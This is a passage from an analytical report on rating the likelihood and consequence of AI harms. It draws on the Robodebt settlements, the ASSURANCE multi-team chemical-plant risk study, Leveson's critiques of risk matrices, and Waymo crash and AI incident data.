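| Legal and administration costs of the second settlement | up to $73.5 million |

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Information Age reports a total of that size from the class action lawyers, who described it as money won for victims or refunded to them. Refunds and compensation come to about $1.3 billion, so the total probably also includes about $1 billion in unpaid debts that the government cancelled. The government loses nothing it was owed when it cancels a false debt. For the people concerned, the harm was having to live with the debt, and the size of the debt is a poor measure of that harm.

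Catherine Holmes, who led a Royal Commission into the scheme, identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been other similar tragedies, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*.

Robodebt is catastrophic on the American military scale by two criteria. A single death is enough, and the recovered money was about 75 times the $10 million threshold (the dollars are Australian, but converting them doesn't change the band). On the Australian government's scale for AI, "severe" seems right, since the scheme did profound harm to a large part of the population that relies on benefits. A stricter reader might say that 433,000 people are not "broad segments of the public" and choose "major". In the 2024 matrix, that choice changes the rating in only one of the five likelihood rows, "unlikely", where it lowers the rating from high to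 medium.

Estimates of how many people the scheme affected also differ. The New Daily gives about 450,000, the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000, and Eureka Street gives 526,000. The 2021 class action had about 648,000 members, although about 202,000 of them had debts that were not based on income averaging. The largest of these numbers is less than 1.5 times the smallest, whereas two assessors who have seen the same tests of a new system can give likelihood estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

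A welfare agency rating the risk of wrongful debts from an AI system can therefore learn a lot from Robodebt about their consequence, but much less about their likelihood. The scheme provides hundreds of thousands of examples of how a wrongful debt affects someone, but only one example of a government adopting a faulty system and keeping it for four years. The share of averaged debts that were false would not help much either, because an AI model trained on payslips would make different mistakes.

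### What the settlements measured

The two settlements show why court awards should not be read as a simple measure of harm. Total compensation rose more than fivefold, from $112 million to $587 million, although the wrongful debts were the same.

By 2021 the government had refunded most of the money, so the judge saw the case as largely about interest. He considered the negligence claims weak and damages for distress uncertain, and he approved $112 million as a very favourable result. The Royal Commission then produced evidence that the victims' lawyers had not had. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, lists misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, among the matters in the case. The later sum reflects what officials knew as well as the harm to the victims.

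The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out how the lawyers proposed to divide the money. Most people who had repaid a false debt could choose a fixed payment of $750 to $1,750 or an individual assessment. The assessment allowed up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. If claims exceed the fund, people may receive less than they lost. Only about 125,000 people registered, so the payments will miss many of those affected. According to Services Australia, Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expects to start making the individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended.

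The notice also provides for extra compensation if the way the government asserted a debt made the harm worse. This suggests that the damage from a wrongful debt can depend on who or what raises it. An officer who answers the phone and corrects the mistake that afternoon does less harm than a system that passes the debt to a collector while the person is still looking for old payslips. The size of a past loss can therefore be used to estimate the harm from a new AI system only if people can get its errors corrected about as easily as the earlier ones.

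### Harms without a price

About 52,000 people in the first settlement had false debts recorded against them but never paid anything. The judge concluded that they had suffered no economic loss, and they received no money. Yet the government had told them, without any legal basis, that they owed it money. In the same summary, the judge called it fundamental that a state have a proper legal basis before making such a claim. The second settlement was to offer them between $350 and $1,000, but only if they could show that the debt had contributed to some further loss, such as an injury.

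The scheme also damaged trust in the welfare system, a harm no one could claim compensation for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that discrimination and harm to human rights are hard to estimate even on qualitative scales. This matters in the EU, where the law counts harm to fundamental rights as a risk from AI. The paper adds that economic losses, physical injuries, lost trust and violated rights may have no common unit. It is unclear how to combine them into one rating, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

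For some of these harms, likelihood is easier to assess than consequence. A welfare agency can run its system on a known number of last year's claims and measure that it wrongly flags casual workers four times as often as salaried ones. But the agency cannot determine from more test data how bad the unequal treatment itself is, apart from the cost of each wrongful debt.

### The worst case or the expected case

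Most harmful events could turn out in several ways, but a risk matrix records only one consequence for each. The American standard defines a catastrophic event as one that "could result in" death, among other things. After Robodebt, nobody can rule out that a wrongful debt could result in death. Read literally, the standard would therefore make every wrongful debt catastrophic, including one that an officer cancels the next morning. This illustrates Leveson's point that rating events by their worst case makes all of them severe.

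Rating by the typical case can miss the most severe harms. The average Robodebt demand was about $4,070, far below the $100,000 at which a loss stops being negligible. An assessor who looked only at that average would overlook the deaths.

An assessor can use the worst case as the consequence if the likelihood is also for the worst case. Three known deaths among 433,000 people is about one per 144,000. At that rate, a system that produced 20 wrongful debts a year would lead to a death about once in 7,200 years. This estimate may be much too optimistic, because three is a minimum and other debts may be larger or collected more harshly. But an assessor who enters death as the consequence and the chance of any wrongful debt as the likelihood has rated a death as nearly certain, which overstates its likelihood by a factor of many thousands.

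An assessor who chooses the worst case therefore has two likelihoods to estimate, that of a wrongful debt and that of such a debt leading to a death. Robodebt provides some evidence on the second, but there may be none for a harm with a shorter history.

Leveson proposes to make severity easier to assess by starting with losses instead of component failures. Stakeholders first agree on the losses they want to avoid and rank them. Engineers then identify the dangerous system states that could lead to each loss and give each state the severity of that loss. Leveson considers this much more straightforward than tracing a broken part forward to an accident, because the same failure may do little harm on a clear day but contribute to a crash in fog. She regards likelihood as the remaining obstacle once severity is settled this way. Her method requires that people can name the losses at the start.

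### When the average is misleading

Past losses are a good guide to future ones if most are similar in size. Some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, which means that very large losses are rare but still account for much of the total. Disease outbreaks are an example, since most die out after infecting a few people, but a handful kill millions.

A made-up case shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than *z* million dollars is 1/*z*^1.1. The median loss is then about $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. Only 1% of incidents cost more than $66 million, yet they cause about two-thirds of all the damage. An assessor with records of 20 incidents has an 82% chance of having seen none of these. In that case, the average of the 20 recorded losses will be far too low, and the assessor won't be able to tell from the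 records.

Lowering the tail exponent from 1.1 to 1 makes the average loss infinite, so collecting more data never produces a stable estimate of it. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that the average loss is finite, but otherwise leave the distribution open. We don't know whether losses from AI are heavy-tailed, but there is some reason to expect it, because many organisations may use copies of one model, and a fault that appears in every copy at once does damage in proportion to the number of users.

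Heavy tails make consequence hard to estimate for the same reason as likelihood, because the important events are too rare to appear in a short record. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst that can happen. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the second Robodebt settlement would be the largest class action settlement in the country's history. Anyone who had used earlier settlements to estimate the government's maximum liability would have set it too low.

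An agency can sometimes limit the worst consequences of a system as well as their likelihood. The counter described earlier also does this by stopping debt notices after 200 in a week. If the notices average $4,070, as they did in Robodebt, the system can wrongly demand at most about $814,000 in a week before someone has to check it. There is no such counter for a model that anyone can download and run.

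### Harms nobody has listed

An assessor must think of an event before estimating the loss from it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that assessors often can't do this for the most advanced AI systems. The economist Frank Knight wrote about situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. With advanced AI, on Carpenter's account, the list itself is incomplete, and a probability has no clear meaning if nobody can specify the event it refers to.

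A harm that no one has imagined has no row in the risk register, so it receives neither a likelihood rating nor a consequence rating. For such harms, consequence is no easier to assess than likelihood.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Their proposal, dark speculation, is a procedure for moving events out of the last group. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and insurance specialists estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with losses from real events, publishes the result, and starts again with a new story.

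One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to develop a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. The specialists can say a lot about the consequence, because the scenario includes the number of passengers and doctors know what nerve agents do, but they have much less evidence about the probability. The cause is new, but its effects are familiar, as when a new drug damages the liver. This is partly true of the broader dangers that Carpenter and colleagues list, such as failures of transport systems and power grids. Economists can study what past blackouts cost, but those figures are less informative about a blackout much larger than any on record, and Carpenter and colleagues caution that each kind of catastrophe may have its own unknown pattern of losses.

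They also calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating. If a disaster would happen λ times a year with an average loss of ξ, and the analyst notices the possibility only with probability π, the analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If a disaster has a 1% yearly rate and causes a $50 billion loss, an analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it unprompted will underestimate the expected yearly loss by $400 million on average. Carpenter and colleagues note that such an analyst underestimates how often catastrophes happen, but not necessarily how bad they are.

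The formula is a weaker argument for speculation than it looks, because λ and ξ are the specialists' own estimates. It measures how far the analyst falls short of the specialists, who may be wrong too. Carpenter and colleagues admit that the estimated losses can't be checked without a real catastrophe. They add an error term to allow for this, but assume that the errors average zero. That seems doubtful for vivid stories, which could easily lead a whole group of specialists to guess too high. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of those who estimate the losses.

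The routine can also make people overconfident. After working through a hundred disasters, an agency may come to believe that few remain, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it could then underestimate the harms still missing from its list. The number of stories it has written doesn't indicate how many harms it has missed.

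## What happens when several teams assess the same system

If likelihood is harder to assess than consequence, competent teams assessing the same system should disagree more about how often it will fail than about how much harm a failure would do. Two European projects on chemical plants come close to testing this.

In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams each analysed the risks of an ammonia store. The store included a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne tank, a pipeline and some pressurised storage, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly, but that the project could not analyse the reasons in enough detail. A final risk figure combines how often accidents happen with how far the harm reaches, so a tenfold difference between two teams' figures could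 come from either one.

The successor project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and compared seven teams' work at each step. Its final report is *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). The teams came from a consultancy, a regulator, a university and several research institutes, and all studied the same real plant, which stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for making fertiliser. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and facilities for unloading ships and trucks.

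The teams visited the plant once, received the same documents, and searched for possible accidents with whatever methods they preferred. Their lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. They then agreed on eleven accidents for everyone to analyse. Six teams estimated how many times a year each accident would happen. The seventh, from the French institute INERIS, instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen.

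The teams assessed consequence by calculating how far the gas would travel before its concentration fell to 6,200 parts per million, a level that kills about 1% of people who breathe it for half an hour.

### The spread on each axis

The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for each accident. Most of the frequencies come from a second round, after the teams had agreed on some common assumptions. The last column is the square of the distance ratio.

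| Accident | Frequency: highest ÷ lowest | Distances | Distance: highest ÷ lowest | Area: highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 26 | 200–1,850 m | 9 | 86 |
| 4-inch pipe between storage areas breaks | 19 | 150–1,434 m | 10 | 91 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 44 | 400–1,275 m | 3 | 10 |
| 10-inch pipe to the ship terminal breaks | 6 | 80–3,466 m | 43 | 1,900 |
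| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 15 | 250–3,201 m | 13 | 160 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 33 | 570–3,800 m | 7 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 250–4,755 m | 19 | 360 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 3,100 | 320–2,200 m | 7 | 47 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 65–10,000 m | 154 | 24,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 615 | 118–2,300 m | 19 | 380 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 14,000 | 200–680 m | 3 | 12 |

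The teams disagreed more about frequency than about distance for ten of the eleven accidents. The median ratio was 44 for frequency and just under 10 for distance. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the teams generally differed most on frequencies, especially for the unloading arms, but they also found notable differences in consequences.

However, the number of people harmed depends on the area the gas covers. If two clouds have the same shape, the one that travels ten times as far covers a hundred times the area. By area, the teams disagreed more about consequence than about frequency for seven of the eleven accidents, and the median ratio was 91. The conversion is rough, because clouds differ in shape and people don't live evenly spread around a plant. By this measure, though, consequence estimates varied about as much as frequency estimates, and which of the two looks worse depends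 on whether consequence is measured by distance or area.

On each axis, one team's estimate accounted for much of the widest disagreement. Without the highest estimate for the truck's unloading arm, the frequency ratio falls from 14,000 to 40. Without the 65-metre estimate for the ship's tank, the distance ratio falls from 154 to 19.

### Why the teams disagreed

Much of the disagreement about frequency came from teams answering different questions. In the first round, their estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. One team had considered 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900 metres. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all the time. When everyone used 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, the factor fell to about 6. This is the "likelihood per what?" problem, and it arose even in a field where engineers are used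 to thinking about exposure.

The teams also used different failure databases, or took different numbers from the same database. Some counted valves and flanges as part of a pipe and some didn't. Some adjusted the published rates for vibration and corrosion.

Shared assumptions didn't always narrow the spread. For the truck's tank, the ratio rose from about 150 to 3,100 because one team's estimate increased more than 600-fold in the second round. Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining spread was about one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. That understates it, because in their own figures the truck's tank and the ship's unloading arm also exceeded that range.

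The team with the highest estimate for the unloading arm listed four causes of failure: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still attached, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first. The team guessed the rates for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may well be, but the other teams could also have been too optimistic if they left out causes for which they had no data.

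Definitions also caused problems on the consequence axis. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated how much each factor matters to the final risk figure. They gave the definition of the scenario five stars, more than any other factor, and gave factors on the frequency side at most four.

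Some of the differences between the teams' consequence estimates came from incomplete science. When a ship's tank spills refrigerated ammonia onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

The teams agreed much better where the physics was well understood. *ASSURANCE* (Hourtolou, 2002), INERIS's account of the project, describes a test case in which liquid ammonia flowed out of a broken pipe connected to the refrigerated tank. The teams used a standard equation and got very similar flow rates. When they modelled how fast the resulting pool would evaporate, their answers ranged from 54 to 264 kilograms a second.

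### Agreement and accuracy

ASSURANCE measured how far the six teams agreed. Agreement does not show that their estimates were accurate, because all six could have given the same wrong frequency.

Consequence estimates are easier to check by experiment than likelihood estimates. Engineers can release ammonia in a field and measure where it goes. INERIS had run large trials like this in 1998 and used them to model what happens when a jet of ammonia hits the ground. But no trial can check the lowest estimate for a rupture of the refrigerated tank, which was once in 100 million years. Engineers can pool the histories of many tanks, but then they have to choose a reference class. So even if the teams initially disagreed about equally on likelihood and consequence, experiments could probably reduce the disagreement about consequence sooner. This difference supports Leveson's comparison better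 than the spread of the estimates does.

An earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems suggests that teams also underestimate their own uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues report that each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. A single team that added error bars to a risk matrix, as the UK Ministry of Defence recommends, would probably make them too short.

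### From estimates to ratings

A risk matrix can magnify or hide these disagreements, depending on its bands. With tenfold likelihood bands, the six estimates for the ship's unloading arm would fall into three rows, with two teams in each. On the 2024 Australian scale, the highest estimate for any accident was 0.8% a year and the "rare" band runs up to 5%, so every team would rate every accident "rare" and they would appear to agree perfectly about likelihood.

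Only a disagreement about consequence could then change the rating. In the "rare" row of the Australian matrix, the rating rises from low to medium between "moderate" and "major". A team that expects gas from the ship's tank to travel 65 metres and one that expects it to travel 10 kilometres could easily fall on opposite sides of that boundary.

The teams' verbal bands were no more consistent. According to Hourtolou, one team called an accident "probable" if it would happen between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million years, a range that another team called "very improbable". A third team's lowest band covered everything rarer than once a century, and the team estimated that all eleven accidents were that rare.

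The teams also used different words for severity. One described irreversible injuries outside the plant as "catastrophic", while another called them "serious". Very few teams kept the same definitions from project to project. Hourtolou thought this had little effect on the rest of the analysis but could seriously confuse the public and decision-makers.

There is some evidence that the consequence bands were easier to reconcile. The teams defined them in different ways, such as by how far the gas would travel, how fast it escaped or how much was released in total. Lauridsen and colleagues still found a very good correlation between these classifications, though they warn that using the release rate alone could lead to larger differences.

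INERIS's way of rating likelihood, by contrast, gave nearly the opposite answer to the other teams' for one accident. In the first round, four of the six teams that estimated frequencies considered the ship's unloading arm the most likely of the eleven accidents. INERIS placed it among the two least likely, because more than three independent things would have to go wrong. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that such a count doesn't consider how strong each barrier is. Four weak safeguards may all fail more often than one good one. (Leveson's proposed replacement for likelihood, which rates the strength of controls, at least tries to address this.)

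The teams that estimated frequencies agreed better about the order of the accidents. In the first round, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident or close to it. This agreement is useful because a matrix is mainly for ranking. The teams agreed less in the second round, when two of the six rated a rupture of the refrigerated tank as less likely than that of a truck's tank.

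Combining the accidents could also reduce the disagreement. Five teams produced comparable maps of the yearly risk of death for someone who always stayed in one place near the plant. The average distance at which this risk fell to one in a million ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, only a factor of two. At one in 100,000, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a factor of ten. Hourtolou explains that such a map balances rare accidents with a long reach against more frequent ones with a shorter reach. Australia's current AI tool doesn't do this. It gives the whole system the highest rating from any category, so one very pessimistic entry can decide the result.

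### A helicopter and a naval vessel

Leveson cites the ASSURANCE report as one of a few scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk analysis, all of which she says had poor results. Her own evidence about risk matrices comes from two military systems that already had official risk assessments. She and her colleagues applied STPA, her method of finding dangerous scenarios, to both systems and compared the results with those assessments.

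The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of the displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which gives a medium rating in the US military matrix. The assessment relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that duplicates protect against parts wearing out but not against a mistake in their shared design. Rigorous development doesn't solve the problem either, because most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, which programmers can implement perfectly.

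The STPA analysis found realistic paths to every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable, and Leveson considered those paths relatively likely. Any higher likelihood band would have raised the rating above medium.

The official assessment also considered failures one at a time and often assumed that the pilots would respond correctly. But a pilot who can manage without any one of the altitude, heading and airspeed readings may crash after losing all three in poor visibility. In 1994, a Black Hawk was involved in a friendly-fire accident after communication broke down between its crew, air controllers and the pilots of F-15 fighters. The official assessment gave loss of communication a relatively low likelihood and did not include this combination of conditions.

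The other system was the software-intensive positioning system of a new naval vessel. According to Leveson, the vessel entered service based on the official assessment, and those responsible ignored the STPA. Within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage. She says the accident sounds like one of the scenarios that STPA had identified.

These cases are good evidence that official assessors can overlook realistic paths to an accident, but they can't show how often this happens. Leveson developed STPA and chose which cases to report. She doesn't say how many other scenarios STPA identified that never led to an accident, or how often official assessors were right to call something improbable. Counting realistic paths also doesn't give a probability, since ten paths that each need several coincidences may together be less likely than one that needs a single mistake.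 The collision can't be used to estimate the vessel's accident rate either, since the crash is what made the case notable.

They are even weaker evidence that likelihood is harder to assess than severity. Leveson disputes the word "improbable" in the Black Hawk assessment, but she doesn't test whether independent analysts would agree on "catastrophic".

In a more relevant project, for NASA, Leveson's team had to compare hundreds of possible designs for future crewed space missions. Nobody had attempted such missions, so the team had no past data for estimating likelihoods, but it could still rate the worst loss from each hazard for the crew, the mission and the equipment. Leveson says that severity was, as usual, easier to handle. This shows that people can rate severity for a system with no track record, but ASSURANCE gives some reason to doubt that another team would have given the same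 ratings.

### How far this carries over to AI

The disagreements about definitions probably carry over best to AI systems. The length of a pipe and its hours of use correspond to the number of payments a welfare system checks in a year. The argument over what counts as a tank rupture closely resembles one over what counts as a wrongful debt. If the AI system wrongly flags someone but an officer notices before sending a demand, one assessor might count a wrongful debt and another might not. They would then disagree on both likelihood and consequence, and more data about the system's accuracy wouldn't settle it.

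Likelihood is probably harder to assess for a novel AI system than for the ammonia store. The ASSURANCE teams had 18 listed data sources, including handbooks of failure rates for pipes and pressure vessels, yet their estimates still often differed by a factor of ten or more. An assessor of a novel AI system has no comparable handbook and may have to guess most of the inputs, as one team did for the truck's unloading arm. Hourtolou also notes that frequency estimates differed most for ships, trucks and unloading arms, and less for fixed equipment. Many AI systems similarly depend on what the people around them do, such as whether a busy officer really checks each flag.

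How closely teams agree on consequence is likely to depend on how familiar the harm is. Assessors have a good basis for estimating the cost to someone of repaying a $4,000 debt they didn't owe, as they do for the flow from the broken pipe. The consequences of a failure that spreads through several agencies at once are more like those of ammonia spilling onto water, where assessors understand the parts but not how they will combine.

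ASSURANCE may also have exaggerated how much teams disagree in ordinary practice. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues note in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that the teams could communicate with the plant's staff only through the organisers, and that misunderstandings about the plant may have had an unusually large effect. A team working directly with a plant could ask the staff how long a pipe was. An outside assessor of an AI system may be more like the ASSURANCE teams if the supplier answers questions slowly or keeps parts of the design secret.

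A similar exercise could test directly whether likelihood is harder to assess than consequence for AI systems. Several teams would receive the same welfare system, the same definition of a wrongful debt and the same number of yearly checks. Each would separately estimate how many incidents to expect per year and how many people an average incident would harm. To avoid the problem with distances and areas, the organisers would have to choose these units before seeing any results. They could also ask each team to place its estimates in the matrix's bands, to find out how much of the disagreement is lost when numbers are grouped this way.

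## What the records of deployed AI systems show

Likelihood becomes easier to assess once people have used a system enough to count its failures. Driverless cars are the clearest example in AI, because companies in the US must report their crashes and one company, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. For most other AI systems, the public record is a list of reported incidents, with no figure for how much the systems were used.

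### Driverless cars

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are reliable. They found that the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, engineering.com). This is the 3/*n* rule applied to miles instead of uses. Even under aggressive assumptions, Kalra and Paddock expected the test fleets of the time to take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required miles. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before the public began to use them.

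Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has almost driven that distance, mostly with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on non-freeway roads with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo crashes | 95% interval for the expected number |
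| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 183 | 157–212 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 80 | 63–100 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 3 | 0.6–8.8 |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the last column shows how much they could vary by chance. The rate for injuries of any kind is known to within about 15% either way. The rate for serious injuries is still uncertain, because the top of its interval is 14 times the bottom. However, human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even the top of the interval, 8.8 crashes, would be a large improvement.

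Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. Its method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first of these found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers.

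The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

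### What counts as a crash

Most of the work in these comparisons is making the human and driverless figures count the same kinds of crashes. Waymo has to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, while people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injuries. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Comparing the raw reports with police records would therefore have overstated the driverless crash rate more than fourfold.

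Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards to account for crashes people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison also depends on the city. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage is larger in San Francisco mostly because human driving is more dangerous there.

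The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is still weak for the mildest crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour, and Waymo says it can't yet estimate a comparable figure for human drivers with much certainty.

Deaths are hard to compare because there have been too few of them. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have resulted in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

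*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo vehicle does not appear to have done anything wrong, but Waymo's method has to count crashes regardless of fault because the human crash rates it uses for comparison do the same. Counting one death raises the distance needed to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from 275 million miles to about 435 million. That rate is also the wrong target for cars that drive only in certain cities, because it averages over every kind of American road.

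Meeting the target would show only that the death rate is no worse than the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require data on about a hundred deaths, or nearly nine billion miles if the cars killed people as often as human drivers do. Safer cars would need even more miles. The likelihood of an injury crash went from unknown to well measured within a few years of public service, but the likelihood of a death, the outcome a risk matrix treats as most serious, is still uncertain.

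### Which software drove the miles

Waymo changes its software regularly and combines the miles from all versions. It acknowledges that splitting them up would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and says that safety researchers commonly pool versions. Pooling is reasonable for judging how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but an assessor can't use the pooled data to determine whether last week's release is as safe as earlier ones.

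Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. If one version drove all of a month's miles and crashed as often as human drivers do, it would have about 60 injury crashes, compared with 11 at Waymo's usual rate, and the company would notice well before the month ended. That version would average between three and four serious-injury crashes, with about a 3% chance of having none. But a version that killed people as often as human drivers do would still have no deaths in five months out of six. An update that made only fatal crashes more common could be replaced before anyone had enough data to detect the change.

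Statisticians have looked for ways to apply evidence from one version of a system to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites work that does this by assuming that the change improved the system. Miles driven by the old version then count towards the new one, but the assessor needs separate evidence of the improvement, such as results from tests run on both versions.

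Salako and Muhammad are concerned with records that leave out details. They consider software that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. It can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two in each way. If the log recorded only the total number of failures, an assessor couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed no dangers, all four, or some number in between. Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to use such data cautiously, for example by assuming the worst, can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

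Some of the missing details are hard to record. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they assume other drivers would have behaved.

The miles also come from a limited range of conditions. Waymo notes that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, and it excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although tucson.com found no federal record of a Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo was surely right to act once it recognised the hazard, rather than wait for enough crashes to estimate a rate, and a crash record alone could not have prompted that decision.

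### Counts without exposure

Companies that must report crashes don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drove. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving vehicles from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, but had no mileage for either company. Without mileage, the Zoox crash rate could be lower than Waymo's or far higher.

The AI Incident Database, the best known database of its kind, collects news reports that people submit about harm from AI. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They explain that a count of incidents depends on how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If the count doubles in a year, any of the three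 could be the reason.

A high incident count for one company is just as ambiguous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both have huge numbers of users, so they would probably rank near the top even if their products were safer than everyone else's. The analysis also cautions that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

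Individual contributors also affect what gets into the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific person often submits many of the reports about an incident. One such person described ending the search for more reports when new articles were no longer interesting or when time ran out. Editors can describe what happened in each case quite well from these reports, so the database is useful for learning about consequences, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often incidents occur.

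Abraham and colleagues tested how well the AI Incident Database tracks driverless-car collisions by comparing it with California's official records from 2019 to early 2025. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, along with their yearly mileage. The database never gained more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.199, which could still be chance. The database also showed only two of the five abrupt changes in the state's figures.

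These sources don't count quite the same events, since the database favours crashes that make the news. It may therefore track serious collisions better than it tracks the total. But most AI systems have no official record to check against, so an assessor who relied on news reports about them couldn't discover an error this large.

### Attempts to supply a denominator

Abraham and colleagues divided the number of driverless-car incidents by the miles driven in California. The number of incidents had stayed flat, and the rate per mile appeared to fall as the fleets grew. They take this to mean that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), and dividing by mileage does not correct for incidents missing from the database.

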